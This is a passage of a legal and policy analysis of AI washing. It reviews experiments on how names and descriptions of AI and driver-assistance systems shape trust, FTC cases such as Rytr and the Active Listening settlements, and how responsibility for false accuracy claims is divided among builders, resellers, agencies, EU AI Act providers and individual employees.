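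Two older studies, which Morabito and colleagues discuss as background, are closer to her position. In their 2019 experiments, Yin and colleagues found that people's trust in a model was affected by both the accuracy its developer reported and the accuracy they saw for themselves. In 2023, Pataranutaporn and colleagues primed people's beliefs about an AI chatbot before a conversation, for example by saying it had caring motives, and this changed how trustworthy people judged it to be. So an accuracy figure in a brochure can affect a buyer's trust, at least until the buyer has seen enough errors to form a separate opinion.

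The word "AI" doesn't always increase trust. Von Felten and colleagues cite work by Langer and colleagues, in which people thought a system called "AI" was more complex and competent than the same system called a "computer", but in some settings less fair and trustworthy. They also cite Leffrang and Mueller, who found that calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much they followed its advice.

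### Names and descriptions of driving systems

The best evidence on product names comes from driver-assistance systems. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. Each driver answered questions about two of five product names, chosen at random. The interviewers gave only the names, without the makers or any other information about the systems (IIHS, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 2019). Of the drivers asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

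The interviewers assigned the names at random, so the differences in the answers come from the names. This makes the survey good evidence of what "Autopilot" conveys on its own, which was one of the questions in California's case against Tesla. But the survey measured only beliefs, and someone who tells an interviewer that hands-off driving is safe may still grip the wheel on a motorway. Few of the drivers had experience of such systems, and buyers normally learn more about a car than the name of one feature.

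The IIHS later surveyed about 600 regular users of Cadillac Super Cruise, Tesla Autopilot or Nissan ProPILOT Assist. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) reports that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Names alone don't explain this order, because Autopilot would then have come first. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television commercials showed them clapping along to a song. The owners also differed in age and sex, and had chosen their own cars. The survey can't separate the effects of name, advertising, design and type of owner, and it too relied on what people told the interviewers.

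An experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, did observe behaviour. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, gave 90 drivers a lesson about the same system, Super Cruise, with the car's logos covered. For half the drivers, the lesson used the name "AutonoDrive" and stressed what the system could do. For the others, it used the name "DriveAssist" and put more emphasis on the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. Both lessons included the same essential safety information, and neither contained anything false. The participants then drove about 31 miles on a motorway with a researcher beside them.

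All but two of the 90 participants correctly answered that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over. The AutonoDrive group nevertheless had more confidence in the system than the DriveAssist group did in all eight possible collisions the researchers described. Both lessons explained that the system detected only vehicles in front. After the drive, 84% of the DriveAssist group still knew that it couldn't detect vehicles to the sides, compared with 44% of the AutonoDrive group. The trade publication Global Fleet Management reported in *ADAS systems inflate automated driving capabilities to users, AAA finds* that 45% of the AutonoDrive group said the system would make them more comfortable using a handheld phone, compared with 13% of the DriveAssist group.

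Behaviour also changed, but by less. In the analysed recordings, AutonoDrive drivers had their hands off the wheel 88% of the time, compared with 77% for DriveAssist drivers. Their feet were off the pedals 70% and 54% of the time, respectively. Super Cruise allows hands-off driving, so the AutonoDrive drivers relied on the system more but did not necessarily misuse it.

The car also handed back control once without warning. The researchers had decided to count a response of more than four seconds as too slow, and by that measure the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.22). When they used five seconds instead, 23% of the AutonoDrive group and 6% of the other group were too slow. The fact sheet, AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), mentions the difference at five seconds but not the result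 at four. A reader would think the experiment had shown that the description slowed drivers' reactions.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the name, because the wording and emphasis of the lessons changed with it. It does show that accurate statements can together leave people with false beliefs, which is the premise of the net impression test. Afterwards, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said that the name made the system sound more capable than it was. The group as a whole still overestimated the system, so recognising that a name exaggerates may not stop people from being misled by it.

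Singer and Jenness describe a 2018 study in which Körber and colleagues used a German driving simulator and gave drivers introductory material that either raised or lowered their trust in a more automated car. Drivers given the trust-raising material spent more time looking away from the road. In a dangerous situation, they were slower to take over and more likely to crash. Nobody can ethically run that test on a public road, but people may take risks in a simulator that they would not take in traffic.

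### Where the findings agree and clash

| Study | What the researchers varied | Beliefs | Behaviour | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Felten and colleagues | "AI-assisted" label on an ordinary mouse | Expectations rose by about 2 points on a 7-point scale | Not measured separately | No clear change in speed or errors |
| Kosch and colleagues | Pretended AI help with word puzzles | Expectations rose | Not measured separately | No clear change in error rate |
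| Kloft and colleagues | Pretended AI help or hindrance in a letter task | Expectations stayed high under both descriptions | People gathered more information | Somewhat better on average |
| Morabito and colleagues | Language model described as better or worse than it was | Oversold models got higher ratings | More and shorter messages on one task | No clear change in quality |
| Singer and Jenness | Name and emphasis in a driving lesson | More false beliefs about what the system could do | Hands off the wheel 88% of the time, against 77% | No clear change in slow takeovers |

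In most of the studies, favourable descriptions raised people's expectations. The effects on behaviour were smaller and depended on the task, and the effects on results were often too small for these experiments to detect.

Two studies disagree about whether describing an AI negatively lowers users' expectations. Kloft and colleagues found that it did not, and confirmed this in a second experiment. In Morabito and colleagues' study, participants whose models were undersold thought less of them. These participants may have found the description easier to believe because they saw low scores next to those of better models from the same company, whereas Kloft's were told only that the AI would make them perform worse.

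Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one experiment, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Describing where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study it helped people catch errors on three kinds of task. The evidence is limited, but it favours specific warnings, such as "81% on busy wards", over general ones, such as "outputs may contain errors".

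Experience does not reliably correct a false impression either. In a 2013 simulator study described by Singer and Jenness, Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people different accounts of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Over three drives, their beliefs moved towards the truth, and those who had read an account that left out the system's problems ended up trusting it least. But in the AAA Foundation experiment, both groups became more confident after driving, even about things the system could not do. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight curve if the set speed was too high. Afterwards, 62% did.

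This is probably because the simulator drivers met the system's limits and the motorway drivers rarely did. A driver can't learn from a smooth half-hour on a motorway how the system will respond when another car swerves across from the side. Similarly, a nurse learns about the transcription tool's errors only if she checks its notes, so a false claim that persuades her to stop checking also keeps her from finding out that it is false.

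### How buyers judge a firm caught AI washing

If customers punished companies for false claims about AI, there would be less need for legal enforcement. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) tested this in *AI-washing* with 401 people in the United States. Each read about a fictional health insurer that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. In the story, a customer fell ill a few months later, received less cover than expected and learned whether the insurer had really used AI to calculate it. Participants then rated the company from 1 to 7.

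| What the insurer said | It used AI | It did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| "We use AI" | 2.49 | 2.44 (false boast) |
| "We do not use AI" | 2.12 (false denial) | 3.39 |

The researchers compared companies that made the same statement, whether truthfully or falsely. An insurer that falsely claimed to use AI scored about the same as one that truthfully claimed to. But an insurer that falsely denied using AI scored more than a point lower than one that truthfully denied it. People's willingness to renew their policies followed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that consumers now expect companies to exaggerate their use of AI, but suspect that a company hiding its use has something worse to conceal.

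The choice of comparison matters, however. Neither insurer in the right-hand column used AI, and the one that falsely said it did scored almost a point lower than the honest one. Part of that gap may reflect dislike of AI in health insurance rather than dislike of lying. The honest insurer that used AI already scored only 2.49, which left little room for a lie to lower the rating. Customers of the insurer that falsely said it used AI also learned that an AI had not decided the insurance claim, which may have been a relief.

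The experiment also concerned whether the company used AI, not how well its AI worked, so it does not show that a hospital would forgive a supplier whose tool got 81% of words right instead of 96%. It does give a reason to doubt that reputational damage will deter every kind of AI washing, as Dickinson's argument about private incentives would suggest. In real markets, many buyers never discover the lie, whereas everyone in this experiment did.

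### Showing that a claim was material or caused harm

The FTC presumes that express claims such as "96% accurate" are material, so experiments are most useful for names, labels and other implied claims. The mouse study supports the view that "AI-assisted" implies better performance. It did not test whether anyone would choose the mouse or pay more for it, which would be more direct evidence of materiality.

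The lack of any change in performance does not excuse the seller, since buyers could argue, as Apple's customers did, that they paid extra because of the claim. If the label made some buyers concentrate harder, as Kloft's results suggest it might, they would have gained something from the purchase, but the claim would still be false.

Proving that a claim caused an injury is harder, because some people would have behaved the same way without it. The AAA Foundation experiment allows a rough estimate. Hands-off time was 88% in the AutonoDrive group and 77% in the DriveAssist group, which received a more cautious description. If the AutonoDrive group would have behaved like the DriveAssist group under that description, its own description accounts for the other 11 percentage points, or one eighth of its hands-off time. The description had a larger effect on false beliefs. When asked after the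 drive whether the system could detect vehicles to the sides, which it could not, 56% of the AutonoDrive group and 16% of the DriveAssist group did not answer correctly. By the same reasoning, the description accounts for about 70% of the AutonoDrive group's mistakes.

Such figures describe groups, but a driver seeking damages may have to prove that he or she personally relied on the claim. Both groups also had some training, so the figures might differ for drivers with none. A lawyer should still check whether a study measured belief or behaviour. In this experiment, the description probably caused a given driver's false belief about side detection, but probably not a given moment of hands-off driving.

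A hospital could test how descriptions of the transcription tool affect nurses' checking. It could give nurses identical notes containing known errors, tell half of them that the tool is accurate enough to use unchecked and the others that it gets 81% of words right on wards, and count the errors each group leaves in. It should use invented records to protect patients.

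## Responsibility when one firm builds the product and another sells it

The ward nurse in the transcription example stopped checking notes because of the reseller's pitch, but the product builder wrote the brochure that the pitch was based on, and the hospital could have run a trial before buying. Each firm can argue that another was better placed to prevent the mistake. An agency can often take action against several of them at once, but it must still decide what to demand of each.

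### Five grounds for assigning responsibility

The simplest rule holds whoever spoke to the buyer responsible. It is easy to apply because the buyer knows who gave the pitch. But if the builder forges a test report showing 96% accuracy on wards, and the reseller quotes it to a hospital, this rule makes the reseller solely responsible for a figure the builder invented.

Blaming only those who knew the claim was false would reward ignorance, although it would catch the forger. A reseller could avoid blame by never asking for a test report, and a product builder could avoid it by never testing on a ward. Knowledge alone doesn't make a firm responsible, because a developer that prominently reports the 81% has done nothing wrong if a customer later hides it.

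Many legal scholars would put responsibility on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply, an idea Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If a ward test costs $10,000, it makes more sense for the builder to run one than for its 20 resellers to spend $200,000 running their own. But the hospital may be able to check most cheaply of all, since it already has the ward and the nurses. If that made the hospital responsible, a reseller could lie freely to any customer able to check its claims.

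Responsibility could also depend on who controls the wording. Resellers seem blameless if the developer requires them to use its copy word for word, unless they have learned from hospitals' complaints that the figure is wrong, since they can then still refuse to use it.

Finally, one could assign responsibility to whoever profited. A company that hosts the software and charges per note earns more when a false claim brings in customers, even if it had no part in the claim. An advertising agency may write the false claim for a flat fee while the reseller collects subscriptions for years. Profit therefore seems a better guide to who should refund customers than to who was at fault.

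Because every ground for assigning responsibility fails in some case, asking what each firm should have done is more useful. The seller should correct what it told buyers, the firm that can test most cheaply should test, and any firm that learns a claim is false should stop supplying or repeating it. US law partly imposes these duties by holding firms liable both for their own claims and for giving others the means to deceive.

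### Means and instrumentalities, from 1922

The Winsted Hosiery Company sold underwear to shops in boxes labelled "Natural Wool", "Natural Merino" and the like. None of it was all wool, and some was only 10% wool. When the FTC ordered the company to stop using such labels unless it disclosed the other fibres, Winsted argued that the trade understood the labels and that it was not to blame if some retailers misled shoppers. An appeals court set the order aside.

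In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), the Supreme Court restored the FTC's order against Winsted's misleading labels. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the deception came mainly from the words on the labels, not from dishonest retailers. By giving shops "an unlawful instrument", Winsted took sales from manufacturers who labelled their goods truthfully. Most dealers had stopped believing the labels, but that was no defence because part of the public still believed them. By the same reasoning, a developer that supplies a false brochure can't excuse itself by showing that the reseller's technical staff knew it was false.

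*Winsted* concerned unfair competition, and Congress did not ban deceptive practices as such until 1938. Courts and the FTC then applied the same principle to deceptive practices, and it became known as means and instrumentalities. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, traces its later uses. The FTC pursued makers of punch boards, which shops used to run illegal lotteries, and a manufacturer that gave retailers a misleading list price to repeat to customers. In *Waltham Watch v. FTC* (1963), a clockmaker licensed its famous name to a firm that used it to pass off other clocks as the clockmaker's own. A licence is normally harmless, but an appeals court held the clockmaker liable because it knew about the fraud and did nothing to stop it.

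Ferguson also points out that the doctrine is less coherent than it looks. Sometimes the FTC and the courts treat it as direct liability, in which the supplier answers for its own false statement even though someone else delivers it to the consumer. At other times they treat it as a form of aiding and abetting, in which the supplier answers for helping another firm break the law. The difference affects what the agency should have to prove. It seems fair to judge a developer by a false brochure it wrote, but a developer that supplied only a working speech model should not be liable for a reseller's lie unless it had some reason to expect one.

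### The Rytr order and its reversal

In September 2024 the FTC applied the doctrine to Rytr, a company whose AI writing assistant had more than 40 tools, including one for writing testimonials and reviews. The agency argued that this tool gave subscribers the means to deceive shoppers, and that offering it was also an unfair practice. It did not accuse Rytr of exaggerating what its AI could do. Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 banned it from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews.

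The FTC alleged that the tool filled its reviews with details the user had never supplied. When someone entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", it produced a review in the voice of a delighted owner whose dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One of them produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of more than one every 70 seconds.

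Ferguson and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson argued that a customer could use the tool to draft an honest review, and that the majority's theory would equally condemn the makers of pencils and word processors. Holyoak, whose dissent appears in the Federal Register (2024), stressed that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted any of the reviews. She also asked why Rytr would offer up to three versions of each draft if it expected users to post them blindly. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* argues that the case is novel because it holds a company directly liable for what third parties might do, not because it involves AI.

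By late 2025 Ferguson chaired the FTC, which was reviewing its past orders under the White House's AI Action Plan. On December 22, 2025, he and the only other sitting commissioner, Mark Meador, agreed with Rytr to cancel the settlement. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) notes that the FTC had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, nearly always to modify the order rather than cancel it.

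In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners recognise three situations in which a supplier may be liable, and explain why they thought Rytr's conduct fitted none of them:

- **The supplier provides deceptive marketing material, and a seller uses it on consumers.** The complaint did not allege that Rytr had written any such material itself.
- **The supplier provides a product or service that is inherently deceptive.** The commissioners considered an editable first draft of a review to be a legitimate use.
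- **The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the product to break Section 5.** The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew its customers were deceiving anyone, or that they had published the reviews.

The commissioners wrote that the law recognises "at least" these three situations, so a supplier can't treat the list as complete.

There was a serious case for the original order. Truth in Advertising's *In the Matter of Rytr LLC* (2024), a consumer group's comment to the FTC, argues that fabricated reviews were the reason people bought and sold the tool, because consumers have no economic incentive to pay for help with honest reviews and Rytr marketed itself to companies and marketers. The group added that the order did not affect Rytr's other tools, including its generators for advertisements and captions. After the FTC reversed the order, Consumer Federation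 of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) called the decision "a green light for scammers".

The dissenters were right that some people could use the tool honestly, which makes it hard to call it inherently deceptive. The commissioners' treatment of knowledge is less convincing. They described the complaint as alleging that some users had generated "hundreds or even thousands" of reviews, although it listed subscribers with tens of thousands. One subscriber generated 39,200 reviews of handbags and watches, more than anyone could write from honest experience. Rytr's own records contained that number, which might have given the company reason to know what the subscriber was doing. The FTC did not allege in 2024 that Rytr had reason to know, so the reversal leaves open whether a better complaint could have succeeded.

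The reversal means that a company that supplies an AI model is not liable merely because its model could be misused. A speech model with obvious honest uses does not become a means of deception just because one reseller exaggerates its accuracy. The developer is in a much weaker position if it writes the exaggerated claim for the reseller.

### The "Active Listening" case

The FTC next used the doctrine in a case involving a supplier accused of doing just that. MindSift, a New Hampshire company, and 1010 Digital Works, a single-owner Wisconsin company, sold a marketing service called "Active Listening" directly to small businesses. They also sold it as a white-label product to Cox Media Group (CMG), a large media company, which resold it to its own small-business customers. The FTC alleged that all three companies claimed the service found likely buyers by listening through phones, televisions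 and speakers, when it only resold email lists.

The FTC alleged that MindSift gave CMG sales language, including the question "Where do you want us to listen?" The language also promised that the service could reach people within a chosen area, such as ten miles around particular zip codes, and that those people had agreed to the use of their voice data. According to the FTC, MindSift also ghost-wrote replies to sceptical CMG customers. One reply described an algorithm that matched behaviour to email addresses and claimed that 40% to 50% of that behaviour came from voice, when the agency alleged that none of it did.

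The FTC made nearly the same allegations against 1010 Digital Works, including the same text of the ghost-written reply, and added that 1010 had supplied sales language to both MindSift and CMG. In the two complaints, the FTC describes the firms as working together and leaves unclear which of them wrote the reply.

CMG added its own marketing to the material it forwarded. According to the FTC's complaint against CMG, the company's website told customers that the technology might seem like black magic, "but it's not-it's AI", and described it with the line "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely." CMG also coached its employees to answer doubters, and the answers it gave them included the 40% to 50% figure from the ghost-written reply. A customer who questioned the salesman's claim was therefore given a figure the supplier had invented, presented as CMG's own knowledge.

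| Firm | What the FTC alleged it did | Counts | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox Media Group | Resold the service and made false claims to its customers | Misrepresentation | $880,000 |
| MindSift | Sold the service, and supplied CMG with it and with false sales material | Misrepresentation; means and instrumentalities | $25,000 |
| 1010 Digital Works | The same, and supplied sales language to MindSift | Misrepresentation; means and instrumentalities | $25,000 |

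DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) identifies the case as apparently the first with a means and instrumentalities count since the Rytr reversal, and treats it as a clear example of a supplier providing deceptive marketing material. Advertising Law Updates' *The FTC's "Active Listening" Settlements* (2026) distinguishes the case from Rytr by contrasting selling a tool with "writing the lie". That distinction is a workable guide for suppliers, although the post warns that any theory may quickly lose force under the current administration.

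CMG paid about 95% of the money and faced only one count, while each supplier faced two and paid $25,000. The suppliers' extra count was for supplying another seller with deceptive material, which CMG was not accused of doing, so it does not by itself make them worse offenders. The FTC did not explain how it set the payments, and they do not show that CMG was 35 times as blameworthy as MindSift. The FTC said the money would go to CMG's customers, so the amounts may partly reflect who had collected those customers' fees. They may also reflect what two small firms could afford. DLA Piper points out that without a settlement the FTC would have had to win an administrative case and then bring a second one in federal court to obtain money, which gave both sides something to bargain over.

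CMG said that its local marketing team had relied on a vendor's materials and that it withdrew them "expeditiously", according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026). CMG settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the complaint does not allege that CMG knew the service used no voice data. If its account is right, most of the moral blame belongs to the suppliers, who paid the least and were the only ones sure to know where the data came from. But CMG could easily have checked at least one claim. The FTC alleged that the lists contained people from all over the country, only a fraction of them near the advertiser. A CMG employee could have noticed this by comparing one customer's list with the territory that customer had bought.

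The final orders of August 2026 differ slightly. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) considers CMG's order the wider one, citing a clause that covers services offered by CMG or any business it controls. The opposite reading seems at least as natural, because the clause also limits the ban to CMG's own group, and the suppliers' orders have no such limit. A ban limited to a firm's own services would poorly suit a supplier that writes copy for other firms to use.

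### Resellers and advertising agencies

A reseller is responsible for the claims it makes, including those it copies, and it can be ordered to stop making them even if it trusted the supplier. Good faith matters more in judging how much blame the reseller deserves. In its guidance for small businesses, the FTC advises catalogue sellers to ask manufacturers for proof instead of repeating their claims. If the manufacturer provides no proof, or proof that looks questionable, the seller should treat that as a warning, especially when the claim is extravagant, such as a promise that phones are listening to every conversation in town.

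A reseller can do this without repeating all its supplier's tests. A hospital software reseller, for example, can ask which recordings produced an accuracy figure, read the report, and check whether the brochure gives the same figure. If it makes no accuracy claim of its own and only lists the product by name, it has less to check, though the name itself may be a claim.

A firm that supplies a product can also be responsible for the seller's deception. Under the standard Ferguson takes from *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), a firm is responsible for deception by independent affiliates if it knows about the deception and either takes part in it or has the authority to control it and lets it continue. The rule for a firm's own sales representatives is stricter. In *Standard Distributors v. FTC* (1954), an appeals court held a company responsible for its representatives' misstatements even though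 it had tried to prevent them. A developer that sells through commissioned agents therefore takes on more risk than one that sells to an independent reseller.

The FTC applies a different test to advertising agencies, which don't sell the product. The FTC considers how far the agency took part in preparing the advertisement, and whether the agency knew or should have known that the claim was deceptive. The leading case is *Standard Oil of California v. FTC* (1978), about television commercials for a petrol additive. The commercials showed a clear balloon on a car's exhaust pipe filling with dirty vapour before the car used the additive, and staying clear afterwards. An appeals court upheld the findings against both the agency, BBDO, and its client, and said that an agency's duty of care increases with its role in writing the text, designing the images and choosing the audience.

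That approach makes sense because an agency usually knows less than its client about how a product works but more about what an advertisement will convey. BBDO's staff were not chemists, but they knew what viewers would conclude from a clear balloon. An agency that is given "96% of words correct" and writes "96% accurate clinical notes" is in a similar position, because it can see that the meaning has changed without knowing anything about speech recognition.

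The FTC has applied this standard to consumer electronics. In 2014 it accused Sony of exaggerating what its handheld games console, the PlayStation Vita, could do. Advertisements suggested that owners could easily play their PlayStation 3 games on it remotely, but the feature worked with only a few games. The FTC also charged Sony's advertising agency, Deutsch LA, alleging that it knew or should have known that the advertisements were misleading. Sony had to offer buyers compensation, and Deutsch LA accepted an order about its future conduct.

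### The EU AI Act

Laws that assign duties by commercial role can be hard to apply to AI. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019, for instance, divides product liability among manufacturers, sellers and service providers. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, suggest that a firm that adapts someone else's model might count as a seller, and also as a service provider if it runs the resulting service. They conclude that the Act is probably broad enough to cover everyone in the supply chain, but that it offers no method for dividing responsibility between firms whose roles overlap.

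The EU AI Act is more specific, at least for high-risk systems such as those that rank job applicants or decide which emergency patients to see first. Most duties fall on the provider, which is broadly the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. If the transcription tool were high-risk, its provider could not state the 96% figure without also explaining how noise on a ward could affect it. A distributor must check that the instructions come with the product.

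Article 25 makes another firm the provider if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

A white-label reseller can therefore acquire the provider's duties without changing the software, although the Act lets the firms divide those duties differently by contract when the only change is the name. A sales pitch might also transfer the duties, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by its promotional and sales materials. A reseller that markets a general chatbot for sorting emergency patients has arguably changed the chatbot's purpose. The original provider must then give the new provider the information and technical help it needs, unless the original provider had clearly specified that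 nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them when it entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) list late technical standards among the reasons compliance was harder than expected. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and emergency triage. They apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A tool that only turns speech into text may never be high-risk, but one that also suggests diagnoses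 could well count as a medical device.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models' capabilities and limitations for the firms that build on them, with an exception for many open-source models. This helps a firm whose product uses a large language model, but probably not one whose product uses a model trained only to transcribe speech.

### Contract terms that shift the risk

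Firms in a supply chain can also decide by contract who will pay for a false claim. In a warranty, the supplier promises that a statement is true, for example that the current version gets 96% of words right in quiet dictation. In an indemnity, one firm promises to cover another's losses from a particular cause. Under a sensible arrangement, the builder would indemnify the reseller if the builder's figure was false, and the reseller would indemnify the builder if the reseller changed the figure or left out the conditions under which it holds.

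Such terms move the cost without changing who broke the law. The FTC can still act against a reseller that has a full indemnity, and the reseller can then only try to recover its money from the builder. How much it recovers depends on the contract's wording and the builder's finances. Suppose a reseller has to refund hospitals $900,000 because of a figure the builder made up. If the contract caps the builder's liability at one year's fees of $60,000, the reseller bears the other $840,000. An uncapped indemnity is not worth much more if the builder is a two-person company with no insurance. Many US courts also refuse to enforce an indemnity that would protect a firm from the consequences of its own fraud.

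Indemnities can also make overclaiming more likely, because a reseller that expects its supplier to pay for any false figure has less reason to ask where the figure came from. Other contract terms are more useful to buyers because they apply before anyone is misled. The builder can promise to hand over complete test results and announce each change of model, while the reseller can promise to use only approved wording, print the test conditions next to each figure, and pass on complaints. But a right to approve copy creates a risk for the builder, which would find it hard to deny knowing about a false brochure it had approved.

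### Four cases

A firm that builds a transcription tool tells its reseller that the tool gets 96% of words right on hospital wards, though it knows the true figure is 81%. It also sends the reseller a convincing report that describes 150 ward recordings. The reseller reads the report and repeats the 96% figure to hospitals in good faith.

The reseller has made a false claim and must correct it, even though it had reasonable evidence at the time. The builder bears most of the responsibility because it deceived the reseller and gave it the means to deceive hospitals. The builder should pay for refunds even if the contract contains no indemnity. The reseller would deserve a larger share of the responsibility if it had received the figure in a one-line email and asked no questions. Once several hospitals have complained about garbled notes, the reseller can no longer rely in good faith on the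 old report to keep printing the 96%.

This time the builder's product sheet gives both results, 96% in quiet dictation and 81% on wards. The reseller's brochure for ward managers gives only the 96%, which is true, but doesn't say that it applies to quiet dictation.

Here the reseller is mainly responsible, because it had the right information and removed the part its customers needed. The builder supplied an accurate document and a product with honest uses, so it fits none of the three situations in the Rytr order. That would change if the builder had also designed a leaflet for resellers that showed the 96% in large type and didn't mention wards, or if it had seen the reseller's brochure at a trade fair and kept supplying the tool without objecting. In the second case, like the clockmaker in *Waltham Watch*, it would know how the other firm was using what it supplied.

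A developer accurately reports that its language model correctly answers 92% of the questions in a medical licensing exam. A reseller puts its own name on a chatbot built on the model and sells it to hospitals as "92% accurate" at a different task, deciding which emergency patients to see first.

The reseller has made a new claim, because an exam question gives the relevant facts in writing, unlike a patient in a waiting room. Although the developer's score is true, the reseller can't pass responsibility back by citing it. The developer would share the blame if its sales kit had placed the score under the heading "emergency care". In the EU, the reseller would probably count as the provider of a high-risk system from December 2027, and would have to declare how accurately the chatbot sorts patients. It would need to test the chatbot on that task to do so, and it made its claim without such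 a test.

An advertising agency proposes the slogan "Cuts your paperwork in half" for a transcription tool. The tool's builder approves it, and the reseller puts it on its website. No one has tested the claim. The agency assumed that the builder had measured the saving, the builder took the slogan for a figure of speech, and the reseller assumed that the other two had checked it.

"In half" is specific enough to need evidence, and none of the three firms had any. The FTC could act against all of them, since each used or approved the slogan without asking for proof. The agency wrote the slogan and would have discovered the problem if it had asked for the evidence. The builder should still bear the largest share of the responsibility, because it had the final say and could have timed 20 doctors with and without the tool for a week. The model developer never saw the slogan and bears no responsibility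 for it, even though its model produces every word of the notes.

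## Responsibility inside a company: engineers, marketers and executives

Suppose one company employs everyone who works on the transcription tool. Its engineers know the tool gets only 81% of words right on wards, but they have never seen the brochure. The copywriter works from the published model description, which gives only the 96% figure, and writes "96% accurate clinical notes". The marketing director then approves a campaign aimed at ward managers. Nobody has lied, and perhaps nobody in the company knows both the test results and what the hospitals have read.

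### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. He called this "the problem of many hands". Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The causes included programming errors, poor testing and exaggerated claims about the machine's reliability, so no single person had clearly caused the injuries.

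The simplest reply is to blame the company as a whole, since it decided how to divide the work, collected the money and can pay refunds. But shareholders bear the cost of a fine, and a fine doesn't show future copywriters what to do differently. Thompson also objected that collective responsibility lets individuals avoid answering for their own part. It would make an engineer who never saw the brochure as much to blame as the director who approved it without asking for a test report.

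It makes more sense to blame people who had a reason to ask about the 96% figure than everyone who could have asked. The copywriter could have found out with one email which recordings it came from, but the engineers could also have asked how marketing was using their figures, and the director could have asked either of them. Blaming everyone who could have asked would again spread the blame across all three. Anyone who changes what a figure means has a reason to check it, and the copywriter turned a share of correct words into a statement about whole notes. The engineers had much less reason to ask, unless someone had told them about the campaign.

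If a company holds whoever approved a claim responsible, everyone can know in advance which one person that is. This may also make people more careful. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students overheard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Reviewing a brochure is less urgent, but three reviewers can just as easily each assume that another has checked the figure. However, the approver can become a scapegoat, as when a junior manager signs forty advertisements a week and can't see the test results. Approvers bear real responsibility if they have access to the evidence and the power to refuse.

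### When individuals are liable

Under deception law, a company is liable even without proof that anyone intended to deceive. Courts also let the FTC act against individuals who took part in the deception or had the authority to control it. In *FTC v. Publishing Clearing House* (1997), an appeals court treated a company president's authority to sign documents as evidence of control.

To make an individual pay, the FTC must also show knowledge. Under *FTC v. Amy Travel Service* (1989), a case about misleading holiday offers, it can do this by showing that the person knew about the misrepresentations, was recklessly indifferent to whether they were true, or thought fraud highly likely and deliberately avoided finding out. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main route to refunds, but courts still use this test where the agency has another.

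The likely results for the transcription company are as follows.

| Person | Order to stop | Personal liability for money |
|---|---|---|
| Copywriter who never saw the 81% | Possible, though agencies seldom pursue junior staff | No |
| Marketing director who told the engineers not to send ward results | Yes | Probably, for avoiding the truth |
| Head of engineering who knew the 81% but had no part in or control over advertising | No | No |
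| Chief executive who saw both the 81% and the brochure and did nothing | Yes | Yes |

The head of engineering knows the most about the tool but faces the least risk of FTC action. The law therefore gives engineers little reason to find out how marketing uses their results, and a cautious engineer might prefer not to know.

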